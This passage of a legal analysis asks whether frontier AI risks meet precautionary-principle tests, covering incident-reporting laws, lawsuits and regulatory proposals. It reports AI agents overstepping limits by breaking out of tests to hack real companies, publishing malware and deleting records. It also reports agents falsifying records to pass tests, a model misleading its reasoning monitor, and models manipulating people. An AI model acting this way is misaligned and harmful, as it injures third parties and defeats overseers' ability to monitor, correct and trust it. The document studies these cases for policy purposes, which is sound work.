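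SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and public data do not show whether OpenAI's internal model exceeded that threshold. LawAI also proposes that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models. Under its proposals, the state could also add new categories by regulation, compel records and testimony, and warn other developers about a shared weakness. Developers now have to report only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a short description.

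One objection is that "getting around its developer's controls" could describe hundreds of trivial events, such as an agent reading a file it should have left alone, and the Office of Emergency Services might then miss a serious one. The Wingspread statement, which also lacks a damage threshold, draws a similar complaint, but the consequences here are much milder because the developer only has to fill in a form, not stop the activity or prove it safe. A short standard form for minor events and a full account of serious ones would meet most of the objection.

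### New York's faster deadline

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. IAPP's *The new frontier* reports that the amendment became law in March 2026 and brought the Act close to SB 53. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the two laws define catastrophic risk the same way.

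The New York and California laws differ mainly in how quickly developers must report and how much they can be fined if they don't. Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* gives the deadline as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while California's limit is $1 million. New York also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services that will take reports from the public as well as from developers.

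California protects employees who report dangers, which New York's Act does not. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), New York's Act covers only models developed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts universities. Because both states define a catastrophe the same way, New York's shorter deadline probably means it learns of much the same events sooner. The public reporting channel may be more useful, because a company in Hugging Face's position could use it to tell the state about an attack that the developer thinks it has no duty to report.

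### Reports after harm, precaution before it

Principle 15 applies to threats of damage, but most of the reporting categories in these AI laws apply only once someone has died, infrastructure has failed or property has been damaged. If the Rio Declaration had followed California's model, a state would have recorded that a factory's solvent might kill fish only after the fish had died.

A reporting duty can be judged as a precaution even though it is not meant to prevent harm directly. A report costs little, and the earlier reasoning about irreversible harm implies that cheap measures need only weak evidence of danger. Suppose an unnecessary report costs $50,000 in staff time, and a timely warning saves $50 million when a model really is dangerous. Under Kaivanto's formula, the report is justified if the chance of danger is above about 0.1 per cent. Even if these invented figures are wrong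 by a factor of ten, the threshold is about 1 per cent. A law that requires a report only after 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage sets a far higher threshold for reporting than most precautionary law sets for a temporary ban.

When reports come late, regulators also lack the evidence they would need to justify a precaution in court. For AI, much of that evidence is in the developers' own logs. Attacks that do little damage could provide evidence before serious harm occurs, but three of SB 53's four incident categories leave them out.

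### Duties that need no finding of harm

Other parts of the same laws apply before anything goes wrong. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* lists the EU requirements. Since August 2025, every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate them, assess and reduce those risks, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack.

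The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities associated with systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. A systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and able to spread at scale. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

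*AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* quotes a passage of the Act's preamble that gives examples such as major accidents and "disruptions of critical sectors". In this passage, the disruption need not be irreversible or have happened. According to Fortune (2026), the Commission's own examples include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

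This is much closer to precaution. Once a model crosses the compute threshold, its developer has to look for dangers, even if the Commission hasn't shown that there are any. But unlike the maker of a pesticide or a medicine, the developer doesn't need approval before selling the model.

The Code of Practice also treats irreversibility differently from the reporting definition. Its list of characteristics that contribute to a systemic risk includes whether the harm would be difficult or impossible to reverse, whether it could happen quickly, and whether it could set off further harm. A developer weighs these together, much as Preston weighed his eight factors in *Telstra*, so an easily reversible harm can still count. The power grid that fails for three days would be a plausible systemic risk even though it might never become a reportable incident. The Code's preamble cites the precautionary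 principle, especially for systemic risks that scientists lack the data to assess fully.

SB 53 also applies its catastrophe threshold before any harm occurs. According to the California State Assembly, the law makes developers explain whether and how they assess, mitigate and manage risks that would result in more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These figures exclude nearly every real event from the reporting duty, but they are less of a problem here because a developer can plan for a disaster that has never happened. Large developers must also send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. LawAI objects that the law requires summaries only of the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a company can limit what the state learns by assessing less thoroughly.

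Compute is easy to check but is a crude measure of danger, because a model above a compute threshold may be harmless and one below it may be very capable. LawAI expects better training methods to produce models that use fewer than 10²⁶ operations and outperform today's best. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 5 × 10²⁵ in two years, which is below California's threshold but still above the EU's. Damage thresholds avoid this problem because they depend on what a model does, but they are met only after the model has done the damage.

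### The Commission's planned investigations

The AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Commission officials were already in talks with OpenAI and another leading developer, Anthropic, according to Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Anthropic had disclosed that one of its models reached the internet during testing and broke into three outside organisations. In October the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information. The office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

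*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, as of 6 December, a Commission spokesperson had said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. The AI Office wants to know more about the breaches and whether they affected any organisation in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

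The main legal difficulty is that the Act exempts research, and both companies' models were being tested. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Commission would then have to show that the companies had a duty to assess these risks and did so badly, but it would not have to prove that the Hugging Face intrusion met the definition of a serious incident. The research exemption makes the duty hard to establish. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches that far.

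### California's suit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026. Xinhua reports that the suit alleges OpenAI violated the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and asks the court to end a public nuisance. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a whole community shares. Neither claim requires 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

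Bonta accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety and of testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes a further allegation that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's inquiry by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. If SB 53 had required companies to report such incidents even when they did no harm, the state would already have had a report of each one OpenAI discovered after the law took effect.

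OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He also said that OpenAI has published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). In the older terms of environmental law, this is an argument for prevention, because the state is saying that OpenAI already knew enough to stop the harm. The warnings in May and June support that argument for the intrusion. But in the nuisance claim, Bonta also argues that OpenAI's conduct could put critical infrastructure and the public at risk. That harm has not happened, so the state will need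 evidence that the threat is real.

The court orders the state is seeking may matter more than the penalties. The state wants $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities it has sued. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the total would be $400,000, though it could be far higher if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and asks the court to order it to stop the practices that made the attack possible.

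## Whether frontier AI risks would meet the courts' tests

In its nuisance claim, California will need evidence of a public danger that has not yet caused the harm it fears. Anyone who relied on the precautionary principle against AI would face the same problem. The fullest argument that AI already meets Rio's conditions comes from three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, conclude that international law obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They do not claim that extinction is likely. Their argument has six steps:

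1. Many AI experts think people could lose control of a system more intelligent than themselves, which might then pursue its goals in ways that wipe out humanity. Nobody knows how likely this is, but the risk is not zero.
2. The precautionary principle protects human life and health as well as the environment.
3. So many leading experts are worried that "the level of alarm meets the threshold" of serious or irreversible damage.
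4. Scientists disagree about whether the threat is real, but under Rio's wording uncertainty is no reason for delay.
5. Precaution is a general principle of international law, and it requires states to act.
6. The human right to life gives states a similar duty, and several international bodies can hear complaints about it.

They base the duty to act on the word "shall" in Principle 15, the seabed chamber's opinion and *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights faulted Romania for failing to evaluate an industrial risk seriously or inform the public. They also offer a weaker reading, under which precaution only helps a state defend a restriction when someone challenges it. This reading is much safer because the EU courts accepted it in *Pfizer*.

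To show the danger of waiting, they quote Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the UN, who told climate negotiators in 1991 that small islands could not wait for conclusive proof: "The proof, we fear, will kill us." But by then scientists could measure the rise in carbon dioxide and explain how the gas traps heat, so the islanders had strong scientific grounds for their alarm.

The claim about alarm is the weakest part of the argument. Extinction would meet any damage threshold even if nobody were worried about it. The experts' alarm has to satisfy what Manson calls the knowledge condition instead, and courts do not treat alarm as evidence. Preston gave little weight to Cheltenham residents' fears because no evidence supported those fears. AI researchers know far more about AI than those residents knew about radio waves, but a judge would still ask them how the harm would happen and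 what they have observed.

In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) warns that humanity "may not survive this transition" to AI systems smarter than anyone alive. A court would probably treat that sentence as a prediction. But Benton also cites the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's models manipulating people online, which are events a court can examine as evidence.

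Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could trigger a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This helps show that the fear is respectable, but surveys, like warnings, contain no account of how the catastrophe would happen.

Elsewhere the article does supply an account, drawn from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that a very intelligent system with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off, to keep its goal from being changed and to acquire resources. Such a system might hide its abilities or copy itself across the internet before anyone could shut it down. This account might qualify as the kind of rigorous hypothesis that Preston accepts in place of data. The story of an AI that turns people into paper clips would not help, and the article itself calls such examples cartoon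 stories. A court would want to know how actual models behave, and there is a good deal of evidence on that from 2026.

### Whether the principle reaches AI

Principle 15, Article 191(2) and the Australian statutes concern the environment. Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution applies more widely, because the Rio Declaration puts human beings at the centre of its concerns, treaties on chemicals and biotechnology also protect health, and the EU court in *Artegodan* extended precaution to health and consumer safety in all the Community's activities. On the other side, they cite the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst, who argued in 2007 that in general international law the principle covers only the environment, and the WTO's Appellate Body, which said in 1998 that outside environmental law the principle "still awaits authoritative formulation".

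A biological weapon is the easiest of the AI risks to bring within the principle, because an epidemic threatens health whether or not software helped to cause it. The Sydney court considered residents' health in the phone mast case, although the statute was about the environment. A cyberattack is the hardest, because its effects vary. Copying a customer database harms neither health nor nature, but shutting down a hospital or a sewage plant might harm both. Loss of control could lead to any of these harms, so whether it falls within the principle depends on which one a claimant alleges.

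Human rights law avoids this difficulty because it protects life against any kind of threat. It binds states, not companies, but a state must also protect people from what companies do. The UN's Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, requires states to use due diligence against "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life. This duty applies even if the threat is not imminent, and a state can breach it even if nobody dies. The European Court of Human Rights has imposed similar duties for dangerous activities such as running a waste site or a reservoir near people's homes.

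These rulings help less with uncertain threats than Druzin and colleagues suggest. Engineers understand how a reservoir floods a town, so the duty there resembles prevention rather than precaution. The Committee has expressly endorsed precaution only for environmental threats. In *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022), it considered dangers that rising seas could pose in 10 to 15 years, but it did not find a violation of the right to life. A claimant would still have to show that a threat from AI is reasonably foreseeable, which again requires evidence.

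### Help with a biological weapon

The fear is that a model could teach someone with little training to make and spread a dangerous germ. Deaths from an epidemic are irreversible, and a germ that has started to spread may be impossible to eradicate. The harm would be both serious and irreversible, so it would meet France's damage threshold as well as Rio's.

The evidence resembles that on virginiamycin. The harm would occur only if a model gave real help, someone tried to misuse it, and the weapon worked. There is some evidence on each point, but nobody knows how often all three would happen together.

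Anthropic added protections against weapons work when it released Claude Opus 4, as "a precautionary decision". The model's test results had improved so much that the company could no longer confidently rule out that it would help people with a basic scientific education do such work, which is weaker than evidence that it would. The finding for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, was stronger. According to *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the safety assessment that Anthropic published with the model, Mythos Preview had probably crossed the company's threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training make known weapons, and could also save experts substantial time.

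There is also evidence that people may have tried to use AI models to develop biological weapons. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that the company has seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which test how much a model improves people's performance, and has blocked "potential attempts" at such misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of harmful activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says more starkly that researchers used the models to develop such weapons. A court should prefer Amodei's cautious wording unless it has seen the details, because scientists also study dangerous germs to make vaccines.

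Anthropic's threshold concerns weapons that people have already developed, so whether the weapon would work does not depend on a new kind of germ. It remains uncertain how much a model's advice raises the chance of a successful attack, because a novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. The Council of Ministers faced similar uncertainty when it banned virginiamycin, and the court upheld the ban.

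If the burden of proof then shifted to the developer, as it did to VicForests, the developer would have to show that the threat was negligible. Anthropic itself describes the catastrophic risk from this kind of help as "very low but not negligible". It was not using "negligible" as a legal term, but the admission would still be very useful to a claimant.

A developer could still argue that its safeguards deal with the threat, as VicForests did successfully in the 2012 case. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic left the filters off in conversations with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026. This shows that a safeguard can fail for eleven months, though not that any contractor misused a model. A judge might therefore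 treat the filters as protection that might not work, as Osborn treated the strips of forest along the creek.

### Autonomous cyberattacks

Much of the evidence here comes from real attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said it had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. The intrusion at Hugging Face followed in July 2026.

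In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In each test, a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. It was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database.

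Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. To test whether this explained its behaviour, Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident with different evidence. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but now attributes them partly to recklessness and to a bias in how the models interpreted evidence.

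The company also built a simulated test that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 per cent of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30 per cent. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

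A separate test avoids part of that difficulty because the model had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Mythos 5 a similar exercise 43 times. In nine runs, or about 21 per cent, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The Institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off.

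No court could now call an attack by an AI agent mere conjecture. Whether the harm would be serious is less certain, because the known attacks did modest damage. But hospitals and water companies also depend on computers, and a judge would not have to speculate much to conclude that an agent that can attack a security company's database could also attack a hospital's patient records. If an attack closed an emergency department for a week, patients could die. Damage to the computers alone would usually be reversible. Rio and the Victorian court in *Rozen* accept reversible damage if it is serious, but France requires the damage to be irreversible as well.

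The remaining uncertainty is about frequency and scale. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work and found no other case as severe as the four incidents. That is reassuring, but it doesn't give an accident rate, because the first stage of the search flagged only 9.2 million of the records for closer review. Developers now know enough about small intrusions during tests that the relevant duty is prevention. Precaution is more useful for an attack on essential services, because nobody can yet say how likely a disaster is.

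Developers could reasonably argue that some of this risk is negligible. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5, which it has released, would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely. Its new live monitors also caught the behaviour reliably. Another monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

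These filters protect the public when they are on, but developers and their partners switch them off to measure what a model can do. A company might therefore be able to make its case for a released product but not for its own laboratory. In August 2026, OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI would then have found it difficult to make its case even for the product.

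### Loss of control

People have already lost control of AI agents for short periods. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked outside companies for days before anyone stopped them. That case was small and temporary, and there is less evidence for larger harms. A permanent, catastrophic loss of control would require models to act against people's wishes, escape detection or correction, be capable enough to stay beyond control, and do enormous harm.

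There is good evidence that models sometimes act against people's wishes. The July agents also coordinated and falsified records, though mainly to pass a test. By contrast, in the four incidents involving Claude, Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

The evidence on detection is mixed. Mythos 5 misled the monitor, and it was also more likely to acknowledge possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic reports that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe, and that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

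Capability is rising, but evaluators struggle to measure it. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, measuring the difficulty of each task by how long a skilled person would need to do it. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that the model could succeed half the time on tasks of at least 16 hours, with a plausible range from 8.5 to 55 hours.

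Automated AI research could speed up the self-improvement that Druzin and colleagues fear. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for such research.

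The evidence that a model beyond human control would do enormous harm is still mostly theoretical. It consists of Bostrom's argument about what a system would do to achieve almost any goal, supported by observations of models recklessly causing damage in pursuit of trivial goals. Those observations make the argument more plausible, since an agent can hurt people without hating them. But attacking a company to solve an exercise is much less extreme than resisting all of humanity.

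Even the extinction scenario would probably meet the *Telstra* test, and it would more easily meet the seabed chamber's standard of "plausible indications". *Pfizer* is probably harder to satisfy, because it seems to require evidence for every part of the causal chain. A claimant before the EU courts would do better to allege a lesser disaster, such as agents that disable a region's hospitals before engineers can stop them.

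### Low risk and negligible risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how a developer might argue its case if a court shifted the burden of proof. Much of it concerns misalignment, meaning that a model behaves in ways its developers did not intend and would not want. Anthropic considers reversible and irreversible threats separately. It argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that no one has noticed. If a model did have such misalignment, however, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe.

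If "very unlikely" means a 1 in 50 chance, and "somewhat likely" means a 3 in 5 chance that the safeguards would work, then the chance of severe misalignment combined with failed safeguards is 0.8 per cent. These figures are invented, and not every such failure would end in catastrophe. But few judges would call a risk of that size negligible if many people might die.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities rather than because of its safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was relatively lightweight and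 relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

A developer would need more than this to meet the burden in the Brown Mountain case, because "low" is not "negligible", and Osborn treated even a remote risk as real if it was not fanciful. The low estimate also relies on the model's limited capability, an argument that gets weaker with each more capable model. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had already raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August. Axios quotes the company's admission that it was less confident in its assessment of an unreleased model, Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer captured increases in capability.

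Outsiders would find it hard to prove the opposite. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers, which is a respectable reason, particularly if a faster race would be dangerous. But a claimant who carried the burden of proof throughout, as Argentina did in *Pulp Mills*, might lose because the other side held the evidence.

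Druzin and colleagues use this imbalance to argue for shifting the burden to AI developers. They cite Judge Weeramantry of the International Court of Justice, who reasoned in a 1995 dissent that the party causing a threat may hold most of the information about it. They concede that a general reversal of the burden does not yet have enough international support. They also suggest that no AI product should reach the market until its possible harms are "fully understood". This requirement is far stricter than Osborn's test and would amount to a ban, because nobody fully understands a modern AI model.

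Access to the files might not settle the matter either. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain about it. Peel's objection to shifting the burden applies here too, because the uncertainty that triggers the principle also prevents the developer from disproving the threat. Shifting the burden is less unfair to AI developers than to a logger whose work may threaten a rare frog, because AI developers can run many of the missing experiments themselves.

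The table sets out the results for each risk.

| Question | Help with a biological weapon | Autonomous cyberattack | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the principle reach it? | Probably, as a threat to health | Only if the attack endangers life, health or the environment | Arguably, by extension from health and the right to life |
| Would the harm be serious or irreversible? | Both | Serious if it hits essential services, but usually reversible | Both, in the worst case |
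| Is there minimum evidence? | Yes, though not of how often the harm would occur | Yes, since attacks have happened | Yes for limited incidents; mostly theory for extinction |
| Does real uncertainty remain? | Yes, about how much a model's help matters | Little about small intrusions, much about disasters | Yes, about both likelihood and mechanism |
| Could developers show the threat negligible? | Not on Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview | Perhaps for released products, not for tests without safeguards | Not on the evidence METR reviewed |

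### How far the sceptics' objections succeed

Much of the evidence comes from artificial conditions. Testers told the models to attack something, switched off the models' safeguards and, in Anthropic's incidents, mistakenly left them connected to the internet. Anthropic believes the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use and that isolating the tests properly would have prevented the incidents. According to a critic quoted by Mowshowitz, the company sent Congress a letter that blamed the misconfiguration and denied that the incidents were evidence of "misaligned goals", but later retreated from it.

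This objection would be strongest under *MyEnvironment*, the 2012 logging case, where existing protections left no real threat. It could defeat a claim about a released model with working filters, but not a claim about the testing itself, since the Hugging Face attack harmed a company that had not agreed to take part. For loss of control, it also supports the argument under *Pfizer* that nobody has shown how reckless behaviour in an exercise would lead to catastrophe.

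Even direct disagreement among experts would usually help the side that wants precautions, because it is evidence of scientific uncertainty. Preston and the WTO's Appellate Body both accept that the support of a minority of scientists can be enough. Besides the 2022 survey, Druzin and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders that put the chance of transformative AI as capable as people by 2043 at only 0.4 per cent. The survey and the estimate concern different questions, and both are older than the models of 2026.

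Under the ordinary duty to assess risks in the WTO's food-safety agreement, an expert's estimate could not support the EU's ban on hormone-treated beef because the expert had not studied the hormone residues. If a tribunal applied the same rule to AI, a researcher's guess that it has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction would also be insufficient. Tests of particular models would be much stronger evidence, even if they didn't produce an overall probability.

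Extinction scenarios also rest on a chain of assumptions. If a catastrophe required five independent events, each with a probability of one in two, its probability would be about 3 per cent. If each event had a probability of one in ten, it would be one in 100,000. The Chamber of Progress, an industry group, said in 2024 that a Californian bill would force developers into "speculative fiction about imagined threats". The legal scholar John McGinnis argues that regulation aimed at preventing extinction should wait until regulators know more, because the danger, unlike AI's benefits, is uncertain.

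Multiplying probabilities in this way shows that a risk may be small, but not that it is conjecture. It can also understate the danger, because there may be several routes to the same disaster. Osborn would accept a long chain of steps if each were scientifically plausible. The EU courts would be more receptive to the objection, because a single step without evidence could make the whole scenario the "mere conjecture" that *Pfizer* excludes. McGinnis's proposal to wait depends on learning enough before the harm becomes irreversible, and a permanent loss of control might leave no chance to correct the mistake.

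If a court set aside the limits on subject matter, help with a biological weapon is the only risk that would pass all these tests for damage and evidence. Trade law would not be an obstacle in principle, because a government could rely on the developer's own assessment that the risk is not negligible. An autonomous cyberattack would usually fail the French test unless people died, but would pass the others if it threatened essential services. Extinction through loss of control would pass the seabed chamber's test and probably *Telstra*. It would probably fail *Pfizer* until researchers had better evidence that a model could escape human control permanently and would then do catastrophic harm.

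## What precaution would require of AI developers and governments

An AI risk that passes the courts' tests gives a government grounds to act, but it doesn't determine what the government should do. After Osborn found a real threat to the frogs at Brown Mountain, he still had to ask whether surveys were a proportionate response.

Precautionary measures range from more tests, to permission in stages, to a ban. For an AI model, the stages might be training it, using it inside the company and releasing it, with new evidence of safety required before each one.

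Further study is the easiest measure to justify as proportionate, as long as the study could answer the question within a reasonable time. Permission in stages has to meet the courts' conditions for adaptive management, including a goal fixed in advance and the power to stop the activity. A ban is the hardest to justify because a milder measure may achieve the same result, although the ban on virginiamycin passed the proportionality test.

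### Five proposals

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build such AI safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The harms they listed ranged from economic obsolescence to human extinction.

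This goes further than the Wingspread statement, which didn't specify how much proof a proponent needed. Kaivanto describes a "super-strong" version of precaution, dating from 2002, that halts an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. Scientific consensus is only a slightly easier standard to meet.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill with a similar aim in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a review process in place.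 People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, contains the sponsors' evidence. They cite the attack by OpenAI's agents, similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and the use of AI to create new viruses. They also quote earlier promises by all three companies to stop or delay their work if their safeguards did not keep up with it. The incidents are good evidence that agents can escape restrictions, but much weaker evidence about AI that could disempower humanity, which the ban targets.

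Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants the law to slow the leading companies down. The harms he names are cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter article, summarises what he would require of companies at or near the frontier:

- a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use;
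- tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or a training run;
- outside evaluators who work inside the company with an employee's access, much as bank supervisors do;
- a waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help to improve the next one;
- capability thresholds that block any model whose safety and security have not kept pace.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports a recommended waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The power to block training goes considerably further than Anthropic's June proposal, which would have let the government block or delay deployments (Quartz, 2026).

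In *People must remain in control of the future*, published by OpenAI on the same day as Amodei's proposal, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

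The last proposal would apply only after a disaster. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model bill for American states. It would make developers of frontier models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Developers could not avoid liability by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

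| Proposal | Harm | Evidence needed | Who must prove what | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of October 2025 | From economic obsolescence to extinction | No minimum stated | Supporters of superintelligence need a scientific consensus that it is safe, and public support | Prohibition until then |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Loss of human control | A model's capabilities are enough | No proof of safety lifts the ban; other advanced models face review | Permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause on advanced AI |
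| Amodei's plan | Cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control | Risk assessments and outside tests | The developer must assess the risk, and safety must keep pace with capability | Staged permission, with waiting periods |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Loss of human control | A model reaches an agreed capability limit | The developer must demonstrate sufficient safeguards | Limits that loosen over time |
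| Future of Life Institute's bill | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or over $1 billion in property damage | The harm has happened | The victim must show that the model caused it | Compensation and civil penalties |

The statement and the Sanders–Casar bill are closest to Wingspread, because neither mentions the cost of restraint and both would stop an activity before anyone has proved it harmful. Unlike Wingspread, they name grave harms. Amodei's plan is closest to Rio, because it concerns serious threats, accepts incomplete evidence and is meant to keep the benefits of AI. Altman and Brockman combine a concern with grave harm, like Rio's, with a burden of proof like Wingspread's, but without any legal force.

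The liability bill applies only after damage occurs, so it isn't precautionary in the ordinary sense. But strict liability works in a similar way to the bond that the Wingspread organisers wanted proponents to post against the worst consequences. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that the prospect of paying gives developers "a powerful incentive" to make models safe before release.

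### Would a ban be proportionate?

An American court would not apply the EU's proportionality test to an act of Congress. The test is still useful for comparing the proposals, because applying it involves weighing each measure's burdens and the alternatives to it.

The main drawback of a ban is that it would delay AI's benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He runs a company that sells AI, and the prediction may be far too optimistic, but even a small part of that benefit would save many lives. A ban on superintelligence alone would leave existing models available to researchers, and nobody knows how many of the cures would need anything more capable. A pause on all advanced development would delay more benefits because it would also stop improvements in models well short of superintelligence.

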